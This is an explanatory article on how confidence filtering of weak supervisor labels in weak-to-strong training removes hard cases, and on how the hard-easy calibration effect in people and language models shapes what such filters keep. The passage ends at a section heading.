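# How filtering weak labels removes hard cases from training, and what that means for high-stakes decisions

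## What is weak-label filtering, and why is it used?

Weak-label filtering is a way of choosing training data for a machine-learning model when the source of the answers is unreliable. Many models learn from labelled examples, which pair an input, such as a question, an image or a chess position, with the answer the model should learn to give. When those answers come from a person or smaller model less capable than the model in training, the supplier is called the *weak supervisor*, the model in training is the *strong student*, and each answer is a *weak label*, which may be wrong. A *confidence filter* scores how certain the supervisor was of each label and keeps only the examples whose labels score high enough. The student trains only on these examples, called the *retained set*, and the rest form the *discarded set*.

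### Training on labels from a weaker supervisor

The reason to have a less capable teacher train a more capable model is that some tasks may have no better teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably judge whether that code is safe to run, so training the model on human judgments would mean training it on flawed ones. Burns and colleagues hoped that a strong model already has most of the relevant ability from pretraining, the first stage of learning from raw data. The labels would then only have to bring out that ability, and flawed labels might be good enough for that.

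Nobody could test this on superhuman models in 2023, so Burns and colleagues used a small model as a stand-in for the human and a large one for the superhuman model. How good a stand-in this is remains in dispute. The researchers trained the small model on *ground-truth labels* (labels taken as correct), had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those weak labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model from the same starting point on ground-truth labels. This last run gives a ceiling, the performance the large model could have reached with correct labels.

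The standard measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

In one of their image-recognition experiments, the supervisor, an old image classifier called AlexNet, got 56.6% of test images right. The student got 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on ground-truth labels. It therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, recovering 41.5% of the gap, or 0.415. A value of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. Values below 0 and above 1 also occur. Some papers calculate recovery slightly differently. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) measures the gain from the student's own score before training, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the others.

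On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its labels came from a model at the level of GPT-2. On predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth. Researchers still use the set-up. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two people spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including training on confident weak labels, and recovered at best 0.23 of the gap on a dataset of chat preferences. A team of AI agents then recovered 0.97 of it in five days. Anthropic, the company behind the work, adds in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that the agents' most effective method gave no statistically significant improvement on a production model.

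### Why wrong labels do harm

Training pushes the student to reproduce the labels it is given, including the wrong ones. Wrong labels do more damage when the errors form a pattern. If the supervisor makes the same kind of mistake every time, a capable student can learn to make it too, whereas random errors contain no pattern to learn and tend to cancel out over many examples.

Burns and colleagues tested these cases separately, using artificial supervisors of equal accuracy. One supervisor used a subset of the information the student had, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly, and it ended up little better than the supervisor. For the other, the researchers flipped correct labels at random until the error rate matched, and the student scored well above the accuracy of the labels it had trained on. They also tested an extreme case on real tasks by writing the weak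 label into the question, so that copying it took no skill. The share of the performance gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

Real supervisors fall somewhere in between. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) summarizes the common finding of several theoretical papers, which is that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. This inheritance can be visible during training. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell before the first pass through the data was complete. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires ground-truth labels.

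Filtering addresses the problem earlier, by removing doubtful labels before the student trains on them. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, including 450 of the 500 it is most confident about. Training on only those 500 raises the *label accuracy*, the share of labels that are correct, from 70% to 90%, without anyone needing to know the true answers. But it also discards the other 500 questions, 250 of which were labeled correctly.

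Burns and colleagues tested filtering by keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the weak supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were only about 60% accurate, but stopped being useful once accuracy reached 70% to 80%, presumably because too few errors remained to justify discarding at least four-fifths of the data.

### One filter, step by step

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) introduced one of the first methods built around this kind of filter. The supervisors and students were open language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size), and each supervisor had already been trained on a separate set of ground-truth labels. The method then works as follows.

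1. Write several versions of each question. For multiple-choice questions the researchers shuffled the order of the options; for school mathematics problems they had GPT-4o paraphrase the text.
2. Put every version to the supervisor and collect the answers.
3. Work out each answer's share of the total. In the paper's own example, five versions of a question produce the answers 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%, so the shares are one fifth for "2%" and two fifths each for "5%" and "10%".
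4. Turn the shares into a single number, the entropy: −Σ p log p, where p is the share of each distinct answer. Five identical answers give 0. The example gives about 1.05 (with natural logarithms), and five different answers would give the maximum, 1.61.
5. Find the median entropy across the whole dataset and drop every question above it. Half of the questions remain.
6. Fine-tune the student on the remaining questions, using all their versions and the answers the supervisor gave to each.

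On all four datasets, label accuracy fell steadily as entropy rose, so the score could be used to filter out less accurate labels. Filtering mostly helped the students. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible ending to a passage, a Llama 3 student scored 78.6% when trained on all the weak labels, below its supervisor's 80.1%, and 84.1% when trained on a filtered set of the same size. But a Llama 2 student on the same test fell from 81.2% to 80.0%, and a Mistral student on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, stayed at 50.9%.

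*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a bigger gain from filtering, with an 8-billion-parameter model supervising a 70-billion-parameter one on school mathematics. Training on unfiltered labels recovered 7% of the performance gap and training on filtered labels recovered 99%, which helps explain why people use the method.

### How to score confidence

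Entropy over reworded questions is one of many possible scores. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 scores, most of which are variations on a few ideas.

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and gives each one a probability. Multiplying these probabilities would give long answers lower scores just for being long, so a common form of the token probability score, set out in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), is their geometric mean. Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, for example, give a confidence of 0.6. Entropy measures how widely the supervisor's answers spread over the alternatives, and a refinement called semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing. A simpler measure, vote share, is the fraction of repeated answers that match the most common one, regardless of how the rest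 divide. Shi and colleagues used vote share with ten worked solutions per problem, so seven matching answers meant a confidence of 70%.

One can also ask the supervisor how sure it is, and the number it gives is its stated confidence. This works badly with small language models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that, when asked in the simplest way, report near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The number also changes with the wording of the request, according to earlier work reviewed in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026).

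Filtering by agreement between supervisors keeps a label only if two independent supervisors give the same one. This can catch errors that asking one model repeatedly would miss, because a model may make the same mistake ten times, while different models often make different mistakes. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) draws this point from earlier research.

The most elaborate option is to train a predictor of correctness. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether the supervisor's answer was right from the supervisor's hidden state (the internal numbers behind its final token). The network learns on questions with known answers, then scores labels on questions without them. A predictor trained on one multiple-choice benchmark worked well on others, but one trained on chess puzzles was barely better than guessing on multiple-choice questions.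 Given one right and one wrong label, it ranked the right one higher only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of these scores can't be computed when the supervisor is a person. Of the 27 methods in the medical comparison, 16 need access to a model's internals, such as token probabilities, which a human annotator can't provide. The remaining options are to repeat or reword questions, ask annotators how confident they are, or measure agreement between people. Guo and Yang consider it an advantage that their own score needs only answers.

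### Fixed cutoff or top n

Once the labels are scored, a separate rule decides which ones to keep. A fixed cutoff keeps every label at or above a set value, such as every answer with a vote share of at least 70%. The number of labels kept then depends on the supervisor and the questions, and a difficult batch may contribute almost nothing. A top-n rule keeps a set number of labels, such as the best 500, but their quality varies, and some of those kept from a difficult batch may be doubtful. Guo and Yang's median cutoff works like a top-n rule, because about half of the questions pass however high or low their entropy is overall.

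Researchers comparing filters tend to prefer top n, because every student then trains on the same amount of data. Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept 50,000 puzzles in all their chess experiments for this reason. For practical use, where nobody knows the right n, they propose a calibrated cutoff that starts from a small set of examples with ground-truth labels. For each candidate cutoff θ, take the error rate r(θ) among the n(θ) labels that pass, and add a margin for the smallness of the sample:

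U(θ) = r(θ) + √( log(1/δ) ÷ 2n(θ) )

Here δ is the accepted risk that the true error rate is higher than U. The rule picks the most permissive cutoff that keeps U under a chosen limit. With the limit at 10% errors, the cutoff was 0.895, and only 16.1% of the examples passed.

### Hard for whom?

A case can be hard for one party and easy for another, and the research measures difficulty in several ways. *Supervisor difficulty* is the chance that the weak supervisor labels the case wrongly. A confidence filter removes cases that are difficult in this sense, to the extent that the supervisor's confidence tracks its accuracy. *Rated difficulty* is a grade that comes with the dataset. Problems in MATH, a widely used mathematics benchmark, have levels from 1 to 5, and the chess site Lichess rates each puzzle by how people fare against it. *Student difficulty* is the chance that the student gets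 the case wrong. Weak-to-strong training relies on a difference between supervisor and student difficulty, since the hope is that the student can get many cases right that the supervisor can't.

Ratings are a convenient but imperfect substitute for the other measures. Burns and colleagues caution that puzzles people find easy can be hard for models, and vice versa. A Lichess rating also covers a puzzle's whole sequence of moves, while their models only had to find the first. When they had GPT-4 rank questions by difficulty, it tended to rank longer questions as harder, even though the extra context may make those easier for a small model. GPT-4's rankings, human ratings and weak-model confidence agreed better on reasoning tasks such as MATH than on some language tasks. So if a filter removes mostly high-rated problems, that is decent evidence that the supervisor found them hard, at least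 in mathematics, but much weaker evidence that the student would have.

A supervisor's confident labels are mostly for cases that are easy for it, so keeping only those labels tends to remove hard cases along with the errors. If wrong answers also do the most damage in those hard cases, the filter may have removed the examples that the student most needed.

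## Why do the labels that pass a filter belong mostly to easy cases?

Under one assumption about the filter, the rise in label accuracy and the loss of hard cases are the same change measured in two ways. The proof is short and also shows which filters this result doesn't apply to.

### Cleaner labels, easier cases

Let e(x) be the supervisor difficulty of a case x, the chance of a wrong label. Let a(x) be the chance that the filter keeps the case, and p(x) how common the case is. Now assume that, for any given case, the filter's decision does not depend on whether the label happens to be right. A rule that drops every question longer than a page would meet this assumption, since it never looks at the label. The share of all cases that are x and pass the filter is p(x)a(x), and the share that also have a wrong label is p(x)a(x)e(x). Adding up over all cases gives

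error rate of the retained set = Σ p(x)a(x)e(x) ÷ Σ p(x)a(x)

Before filtering, the error rate is the average of e(x), the supervisor's chance of mislabelling case x, over all cases. After filtering, it is the average of e(x) over the retained cases. So if filtering cuts the error rate from 33% to 10%, the average difficulty for the supervisor, measured by e(x), has also fallen from 33% to 10%. The whole improvement comes from keeping easier cases, because filtering doesn't make the supervisor any better at labelling a given case.

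A school could raise its average marks the same way, by removing the hard questions from its exam. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the same identity for AI test scores. A model's score is the average of its performance at each difficulty, weighted by the share of questions at that difficulty. Two models that differ only on hard questions can therefore get nearly the same score on a benchmark with mostly easy ones.

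A better confidence score makes a filter more likely to remove the hard cases. The theory behind this comes from work on classifiers that may decline to answer, which goes back to a 1970 paper by Chow. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that when a filter must keep at least a set share of the cases, the best one keeps every case whose expected loss is below a cutoff, drops every case above it, and settles ties at random. If all errors are equally bad, the expected loss is e(x). The same kind of rule is best when the aim is to keep as many cases as possible within a limit on errors, as it is for the calibrated cutoff that Uzunoğlu and colleagues proposed.

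A random filter would keep hard cases in proportion to their share of the data, and an ideal one would remove every case above the difficulty cutoff. Real filters fall between the two, partly because a supervisor's confidence can be badly wrong on hard questions.

### How the mix changes

For practical purposes it helps to group cases into levels. The *coverage* of a level is the share of its cases that pass the filter, and the mix after filtering follows from it:

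share after filtering = share before × coverage of the level ÷ overall coverage

The resulting change in the mix of easy and hard cases is the *difficulty shift*. It depends only on the ratios between the coverages, so a filter with coverages of 80%, 40% and 10% produces the same mix as a much stricter one with coverages of 8%, 4% and 1%.

*Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) uses "enrichment" to mean a group's share of the labels after filtering divided by its share before. An image classifier labelled photographs of the sky, and the researchers kept the labels to which it gave a probability of at least 95%. Enrichment was above one for clear sky, the easiest class, and below one for mixed cloud, the hardest, however many ground-truth labels the classifier had started with. Between 95% and 98% of the kept labels were correct, but so were 66% to 73%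 of the rejected ones.

### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 questions, of which 500 are easy, 300 medium and 200 hard. The accuracies and coverages in the table are invented, but both fall as questions get harder, as they usually do.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Supervisor accuracy | 90% | 60% | 20% | 67% |
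| Coverage | 80% | 40% | 10% | 54% |
| Labels kept | 400 | 120 | 20 | 540 |
| Accuracy of kept labels | 95% | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| Correct labels before filtering | 450 | 180 | 40 | 670 |
| Correct labels after filtering | 380 | 96 | 8 | 484 |
| Share of the set before | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| Share of the set after | 74% | 22% | 4% | 100% |

The filter raises label accuracy from 67% to about 90%, but it also reduces the share of hard questions from 20% to about 4% and the number of correct hard labels from 40 to 8. The student now sees only 20 hard questions, and 12 of them are labeled with wrong answers.

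If the kept labels had been no more accurate than the rest of their level, overall accuracy would have risen only to 81%, so the change in the mix of levels accounts for about 14 of the 23 percentage points gained. The other 9 come from the kept labels being more accurate than average for their level. Under the assumption above, this too must be because the filter picked the easier questions within each level.

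The filter was also useful at the hard level, where it removed 148 wrong labels along with 32 correct ones. No one could have told the correct labels from the wrong ones by confidence score alone. Collecting more data increases the number of correct hard labels but not their share. Getting 40 of them through this filter would take 1,000 hard questions instead of 200, and if the easy and medium questions grew in proportion, hard questions would still make up about 4% of the retained set.

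### The older trade-off

Researchers weighed the quantity of weak labels against their quality before anyone applied the idea to large language models. In *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022) worked with labels from simple rules written by experts, such as marking a review as positive if it contains the word "good". When several rules applied to the same text, another method combined their votes into one label. Researchers usually trained on every label the rules produced, but Lang and colleagues kept only the examples whose labels agreed with those of their nearest neighbours, the texts that a pretrained language model represented most similarly.

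The experiments covered seven text datasets, five ways of combining the rules and two student models, for 70 combinations in all. Selection improved average accuracy in 61 of them, and the mean gain over all 70 was 3.65 percentage points. These gains relied on ground-truth labels to choose what fraction of the data to keep. For anyone without such labels, keeping 60% gave the best median gain, 1.7 points. These accuracies cover whole test sets, so they could rise even if accuracy on the hard cases fell.

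Lang and colleagues also derived a bound on the student's extra error compared with the best model of its kind, for questions with two possible answers. Leaving out minor terms, the bound is proportional to

1 ÷ (1 − α − γ) × 1 ÷ √n

where n is the number of labels kept, and α and γ are the error rates among the labels that give one answer and the other. Apply this to the earlier filter that kept half of the labels and raised their accuracy from 70% to 90%, with errors equally common for both answers. Filtering halves the error factor from 2.5 to 1.25, while having half as many labels multiplies the bound by √2, or about 1.41. On balance the bound falls by nearly 30%, so filtering looks worthwhile.

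The theorem behind this bound assumes that the rules and the student see different views of each case, and that the two views are unrelated once the true answer is fixed. Because of this assumption, the bound does not account for the loss of hard cases. In the motivating example, a rule reads a radiologist's note and the student sees only the X-ray. If clear notes are no more likely to accompany easy images than difficult ones, selecting clear notes leaves the mix of images unchanged. That is a strong assumption even for X-rays, and it fails when the supervisor and student read the same question and find many of the same things difficult.

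Lang and colleagues acknowledge that selection may keep only "easy" examples, but they argue that the full set was already biased, since keyword rules never label a text without the keywords. They also prefer discarding doubtful labels to correcting them by a vote among neighbouring examples, because the neighbours of hard cases may be mostly mislabelled too. They advise checking the student model against ground-truth labels from the full range of cases and, where the stakes are high, checking its performance on subgroups.

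### Where the derivation stops

The identity is about supervisor difficulty. If a supervisor always gives the same answer to the same question, e(x) is either 0 or 1, so a "hard" case is one that it labelled wrongly. The claim that cleaner sets are easier is then true by definition. Testing the claim empirically requires a separate measure of difficulty, usually rated difficulty.

Those ratings match e(x) only loosely. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated how difficult questions in six datasets were for language models, using the answers of several thousand models. Most of the human-based measures they tried, such as school grade, correlated weakly with these estimates or not at all. The number of reasoning steps in a solution correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on one set of school mathematics problems and at −0.08 on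 MATH. *RIDE* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.34 between human ratings and model difficulty, based on 35 models and 2,000 mathematics questions.

A small shift in ratings after filtering is weak evidence that the supervisor's hard cases survived. If the correlation between ratings and e(x) were also around 0.34, and the relation roughly linear, a filter that lowered average e(x) by one standard deviation would lower the average rating by only about a third of a standard deviation. Difficulty averaged over many models is itself only a substitute for one supervisor's error rate.

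The assumption fails when a filter checks the answer. Suppose a checker accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones at every difficulty level in the 1,000-question example. It passes 602 labels, and 89% of them are correct, almost the same as before. But it passes 32 correct labels for hard questions instead of 8, and hard questions make up 11% of all passed labels instead of 4%.

A perfect checker would pass all 40 correct hard labels and no wrong ones. Even then, hard questions would make up only 6% of the retained set, because the supervisor answered so few of them correctly. The hard share can therefore mislead on its own, so it helps to know the number of correct hard labels too.

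Choosing among several answers can do even better, since it can find a correct label for a question whose first label was wrong. If the supervisor has a 20% chance of solving each hard question on each attempt, it has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. With a perfect checker to pick the right answer, about 134 of the 200 hard questions would get correct labels. But if the supervisor makes the same mistake every time, more attempts don't help.

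Real checkers have trouble with hard questions too. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers on 12 benchmarks. As problems got harder, the models accepted correct answers less often, but how often they rejected wrong answers showed no clear trend. If the checker in the example accepted only 40% of correct answers at the hard level, it would pass 16 correct hard labels and 32 wrong ones. The study also found that weaker models' mistakes were easier to catch than stronger models' mistakes, which is encouraging for filtering weak labels.

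*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) notes that weak checkers often accept wrong answers. It argues that when there are many candidate answers, a checker can miss some correct ones and still be useful, as long as those it accepts are reliable. This favours using a strict checker and many attempts on hard questions.

A filter that looks at the answer can still favour easy cases. The correctness predictor that Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained favoured lower-rated chess puzzles. To separate the effect of easier puzzles from the effect of more accurate labels, they built a comparison set with the same ratings but the label accuracy of unfiltered data.

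### Why reweighting can't restore the missing cases

One remedy is to give the surviving hard examples more weight in training, a method statisticians call importance weighting. Each example's weight is its difficulty level's original share of the data divided by that level's share after filtering. In the 1,000-question example, the weights are about 0.7 for easy questions, 1.35 for medium and 5.4 for hard, which restore the original mix of 50% easy, 30% medium and 20% hard.

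If a level has zero coverage, it has no examples to weight. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that when the training data include every kind of case the model will meet, the correctly weighted training loss equals, on average, the loss on the cases of interest. It also proves that when some kinds are missing, the weighted loss is too low for every possible model, because mistakes on the missing cases add nothing to it. Training can then settle on a model that fails on all the missing cases.

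The paper illustrates this with red and blue points in a grid of four squares, where the training data comes from only the two squares on the left. Importance weighting still worked well across the whole grid in one version of the problem, but it failed completely in another. The paper's own method succeeded in both, but it used a correctly labelled example from each missing square, and a weak supervisor has trouble providing correct labels for hard cases.

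Low coverage causes a different problem, because weighted estimates become highly variable when some kinds of case are very rare in the training data (*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, 2019). In the example, the 20 surviving hard labels now carry a fifth of the total weight, and 12 of them are wrong. Wrong hard labels rise from 2% to 12% of the training signal, and weighted label accuracy falls from 90% to just under 80%, losing almost half the gain from filtering. By a standard formula for effective sample size (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares), the 540 labels are equivalent to about 296 equally weighted ones.

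*Mandoline* (2021) describes a similar loss when researchers weight examples to estimate results on new data. If very few examples come from the region that matters, those few can get such high weights that the estimate is worse than one that ignores the shift between the old and new data.

Methods that find hard examples by how badly the model fits them also pick out mislabeled ones. *Distributionally robust optimization* trains a model on the part of the data where its loss is highest. *DORO* (2021) found that this made training unstable, because that part also contains the most outliers. After the researchers removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss, the method became stable and performed well. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018) describes the same conflict between older techniques. Some give more weight to hard examples to learn more from them,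 while techniques for noisy data usually give less weight to examples with high loss, because their labels may be wrong.

Weighting also does little when a model is big enough to fit all its training data almost perfectly, according to earlier research summarized in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021). The paper shows that a different loss function can restore the effect, but wrong labels on hard cases would then influence the model more too.

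Guo and Yang tested the opposite weighting. They kept every question and gave each answer a weight that rises with its share of the supervisor's votes, so questions that were hard for the supervisor have less effect on the student. Under their formula, a question on which five answers split two, two and one has about 37% of the influence of one on which all five agree.

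## How does the hard-easy effect change what a confidence filter keeps?

A confidence filter removes hard cases only to the extent that the supervisor is less confident about them. How far that confidence can be trusted depends on its *calibration*, or how closely it matches the supervisor's actual accuracy. If a supervisor is well calibrated, 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. People and language models are often overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the *hard-easy effect*. Their confidence still falls as questions get harder, but by less than their accuracy does.

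### The effect in people

The best-known evidence comes from experiments that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published in 1977. *Calibration of Probabilities*, an earlier review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), describes them. Participants chose between two answers to a general-knowledge question, then gave the probability that they had chosen correctly, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%.

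When the researchers sorted the results by difficulty, they found that the most knowledgeable participants were underconfident on the easiest questions and the least knowledgeable were overconfident on the hardest. To check whether mixing hard and easy questions in one long test had caused this, they made two separate 50-question tests. They gave the hard test to 48 people and the easy one to 45 others, and found essentially the same pattern.

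Across 16 experiments of this kind, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The correlation between the two was 0.91, so participants' confidence ranked the tasks by difficulty nearly correctly but understated the differences between them. On two extremely difficult tasks, judging whether a European or an Asian child had drawn a picture and predicting whether a stock would rise or fall, people's confidence had no visible relation to their accuracy.

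Expertise did not fix calibration. Psychology graduate students were no better calibrated on psychology questions than on general-knowledge questions, and they got 76% right on both. This suggests that expert annotators help a filter mainly by getting more answers right, and may be no better than others at recognizing which of their answers are wrong. Weather forecasters, who state probabilities every day and soon learn what happened, were a rare example of good calibration.

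### Noise, question selection or bias?

The simplest explanation for the hard-easy effect is that confidence is a noisy measure of accuracy. Statisticians call this mechanism regression to the mean. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues favour this explanation in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), drawing on Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) and Krueger and Mueller (2002).

Suppose a supervisor's chance of being right varies from case to case around an average m, and the supervisor has only a rough impression of that chance for each case. Its best estimate then lies somewhere between the impression and m. For cases on which its true accuracy is a, its average confidence will be

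average confidence = m + k(a − m)

where k is the variance of true accuracy divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. With no noise, k is 1 and confidence matches accuracy. If m is 70% and k is 0.5, average confidence is 80% on cases that the supervisor gets right 90% of the time, and 60% on cases that it gets right 50% of the time. So it is 10 points underconfident on the easier cases and 10 points overconfident on the harder ones, without any vanity or wishful thinking.

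If the noise and the variation in accuracy both follow a normal distribution, this supervisor is also perfectly calibrated overall. For example, 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The calibration errors show up only when someone sorts the cases by difficulty, so they are easy to miss.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that much of the reported hard-easy effect comes from how researchers measure it. Because the confidence scale has ends, someone who is certain can err only by reporting too little confidence, and someone who is guessing can err only by reporting too much. Overconfidence is also calculated as confidence minus accuracy, so a lucky run of correct answers raises measured accuracy and lowers measured overconfidence. This makes the two measurements correlate even if there is no underlying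 relationship.

Overconfidence also depends on how the questions are selected. Quiz writers like surprising facts, where a sensible guess is often wrong. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of questions that researchers had selected in various ways with 35 sets drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the world's countries. Average confidence was 73% for both, but accuracy was 64% on the selected sets and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points and 1 point respectively. Difficulty alone did not explain this gap, because among sets with the same accuracy of 65%, overconfidence was still 10 points on the selected sets and 5 on the random ones.

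They then corrected for the two measurement problems, using 17 random sets from their own laboratory. Before the corrections, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each additional point of accuracy. Afterwards it fell by 0.20, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They advise caution about the 0.20 figure because each correction requires its own assumptions.

This is a strong case against treating the effect as proof of a bias in human thinking, but much of the effect would still influence what a filter keeps. The lucky-run problem would not, since it affects only the researchers' statistics. Noise in the reported scores changes which labels pass because the filter uses those scores. Misleading questions also matter because they produce wrong labels with high confidence.

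### The same pattern in language models

Michael and colleagues tested 11 language models and found that their confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, where they got 58.6% right. All but the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were much easier for them.

Those tests differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built one in which only the difficulty changes. A model receives a person's sex and current age, predicts their age at death, and gives the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the actual probability, so the researchers don't have to estimate accuracy from a limited number of right and wrong answers. This also avoids the lucky-run problem.

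| | Average confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year (hardest) | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Within 20 years (easiest) | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The effect was much weaker in the five models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When difficulty rose by 10 percentage points, their overconfidence grew by about 1.7 points on average, compared with 7.3 points for the six ordinary chat models. Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence grew by almost 10 points, so its confidence hardly changed as questions got harder.

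The lifespan test may make the models look better than they are, because the difficulty is visible in the question. Guessing within one year is obviously harder than guessing within 20, whereas a difficult medical or legal case may look routine. Reasoning doesn't reliably help on other tasks either. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate population statistics, such as rates of disease, and to give a range that they were 95% sure contained the true value. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, and longer reasoning didn't consistently improve this.

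In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found the hard-easy pattern in three models answering exam questions, though the models' confidence varied even less with difficulty than people's does. When asked for an answer and a confidence together, Llama 3 got 90% of high-school biology questions right, with a calibration error of 2 points. It got 31% of expert chemistry questions right, with an error of 51 points. If nearly all of that 51-point error was overconfidence, the model's stated confidence was about 80% on questions it usually got wrong.

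Other confidence scores had the same weakness. Using the probability Llama 3 assigned to its answer reduced the chemistry error to 29 points, and combining stated confidence across three repeated answers raised it to 59.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports a similar result for multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Models were most overconfident on rare languages on which they performed poorly, such as COBOL and Prolog, and were well calibrated or underconfident on common ones, such as Python.

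Xu and colleagues also asked models to read 10 questions and estimate how many they could get right, without answering any. For GPT-4o, this cut the calibration error on expert chemistry from 49 points to 16. But for Llama 3 it raised the error on high-school biology from 2 points to 10, probably by making the model underconfident. The method would also be awkward to use in a filter, since an estimate for a group of 10 questions doesn't identify which labels to keep.

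### A shared sense of difficulty

Even when confidence follows difficulty, it may not reflect what is difficult for a particular supervisor. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then compared the predictions with the results. On factual questions, most of the variation in confidence followed a single scale of difficulty that the models shared. The models differed mainly in the level of apparent difficulty at which they began to predict failure.

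This shared scale was a fairly poor guide to performance. On general-knowledge questions, the correlation between the models' collective estimate of a question's difficulty and its actual difficulty was 0.59. Much of that correlation came from questions on which nearly all the models agreed. On the rest, where between 10% and 90% of models were confident and between 10% and 90% were right, the correlation was only 0.23.

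Moran and Whiting also tested whether a model's own confidence or the average confidence of all the models better predicts whether that model will be right. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so guessing would score 50%. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the model's own confidence scored 62% and the average scored 75%. The average scored higher in six of the seven comparisons, and the two were almost equal in the seventh.

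In mathematics, differences in confidence between models did predict which of them would solve a problem, but not reliably when both were reasoning models. The reasoning models often solved the problem before reporting their confidence, so mathematics may not be a real exception.

If a supervisor is unusually good at one kind of question that most models find hard, a filter based on its confidence before answering may discard those questions even though their labels are mostly right. The filter may also keep questions that look easy but that this supervisor tends to get wrong. The finding applies less directly to scores that use the supervisor's actual answers, such as agreement between repeated attempts. Solving the problem first is an advantage for filtering, where the score only needs to identify wrong labels, even though it may not count as self-knowledge.

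### When an easy-looking problem isn't

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested what happens when misleading text makes a problem harder. The experiment used 60 graduate-level economics problems, each in a clean version and a version with a red herring, an irrelevant passage that doesn't change the correct answer. Thirty-eight models answered every version several times. Each model also separately rated the problems' difficulty without solving them.

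The red herring reduced accuracy by about 12 percentage points overall, and the loss was greatest on the problems the models had rated easiest.

| Model's own rating of the clean problem | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, with red herring | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 |
| Second quarter | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 |
| Third quarter | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 |
| Hardest quarter | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 |

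Part of this pattern arises because a model that never solves the clean version of a problem can't do any worse on the other version. This was the case for 42% of the model-problem pairs in the hardest quarter and 14% in the easiest. Without those pairs, the loss still shrank as rated difficulty rose, but the trend was weaker and only marginally significant.

The models also rated the misleading versions about 0.2 points easier than the clean ones on a 10-point scale, although that difference might be due to chance. The models rated difficulty, so the experiment doesn't directly show what confidence they would have stated. But it does show that the ratings were a weak basis for selection, because they separated the hardest quarter of problems from the rest reasonably well and barely distinguished the other three quarters.

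Repeating the question might not have exposed the errors either. The models gave nearly the same answer across attempts, with or without the red herring, so a score based on agreement would hardly have changed while accuracy fell. However, Akimitsu ran the models at a setting that minimizes randomness, and more varied sampling or rewording the question could reveal more disagreement.

### What a fixed cutoff lets through

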